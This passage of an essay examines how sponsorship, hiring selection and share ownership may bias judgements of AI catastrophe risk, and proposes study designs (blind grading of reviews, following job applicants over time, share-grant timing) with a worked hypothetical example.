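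Sponsorship bias in AI research should be studied the way Barnes and Bero studied it in research on passive smoking. Researchers could collect review articles on catastrophe risk, have people grade each conclusion without seeing the authors' names, and then look up who paid, counting both companies and safety funders as sponsors. Readers should discount both kinds of review if safety-funded ones nearly always found a serious danger and company-funded ones nearly always found none.

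### Believers who join and employees who come to believe

People at AI companies may be confident because confident people apply for the jobs, or because the jobs make them confident. Coxon's account, though only one man's impression, shows how hard it is to tell which. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the danger but are caught up in trying to beat their rivals. The two companies build similar products and both give employees shares, so money alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Anthropic may have hired people who were already more worried, or its staff may have learned to worry from their colleagues.

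Motivated reasoning and selection call for different remedies. If owning shares makes people worry less about the danger, a company could let people who own none decide about releases. That wouldn't correct for selection, since a reviewer without shares may still have joined because she thought the danger was small. To correct for that, the company would also need reviewers who had never wanted to work there.

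Selection can be dangerous even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten groups could build a system with a true catastrophe risk of 10%. Their estimates range from 1% to 30%, and each will go ahead only if its own estimate is below 2%. Nine hold back, and the one that most underestimates the risk builds the system. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Conversely, if any one group can stop a project, the most frightened group can block something worthwhile.

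To separate selection from acquired bias, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they join an AI company. Researchers have done similar follow-up before. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they went back in 2019 to people who had answered the 2016 survey. A new study could ask doctoral students in machine learning to estimate AI's benefits and risks, then follow them for several years. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got a job at an AI company and those who narrowly missed out, because the two groups should be alike in most other ways.

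Suppose students who never apply put catastrophe risk at 14% on average, while borderline applicants put it at 8%, both those who are then hired and those who are rejected. The gap of six percentage points is due to selection, since nobody has started work yet. Two years later the recruits say 4% and the rejected applicants say 7%. The recruits' estimate has fallen by four points and the rejected applicants' by one, so working at the company lowered the recruits' estimate by about three points.

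Those three points could still reflect knowledge, because the recruits may have seen safety work that impressed them. The researchers should also ask for forecasts that they can check within a year, such as how often a new model will break its instructions in tests. The recruits have probably learned something if their forecasts become more accurate than those of the rejected applicants, but probably not if they only become more hopeful.

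Jumps in share prices offer another way to check for motivated reasoning. Some employees receive large grants of shares just before a jump and others just after, often because of when they happened to be hired. If those who received shares before the jump became less worried about catastrophe than colleagues who did the same work and saw the same test results, the money would be the most likely cause.
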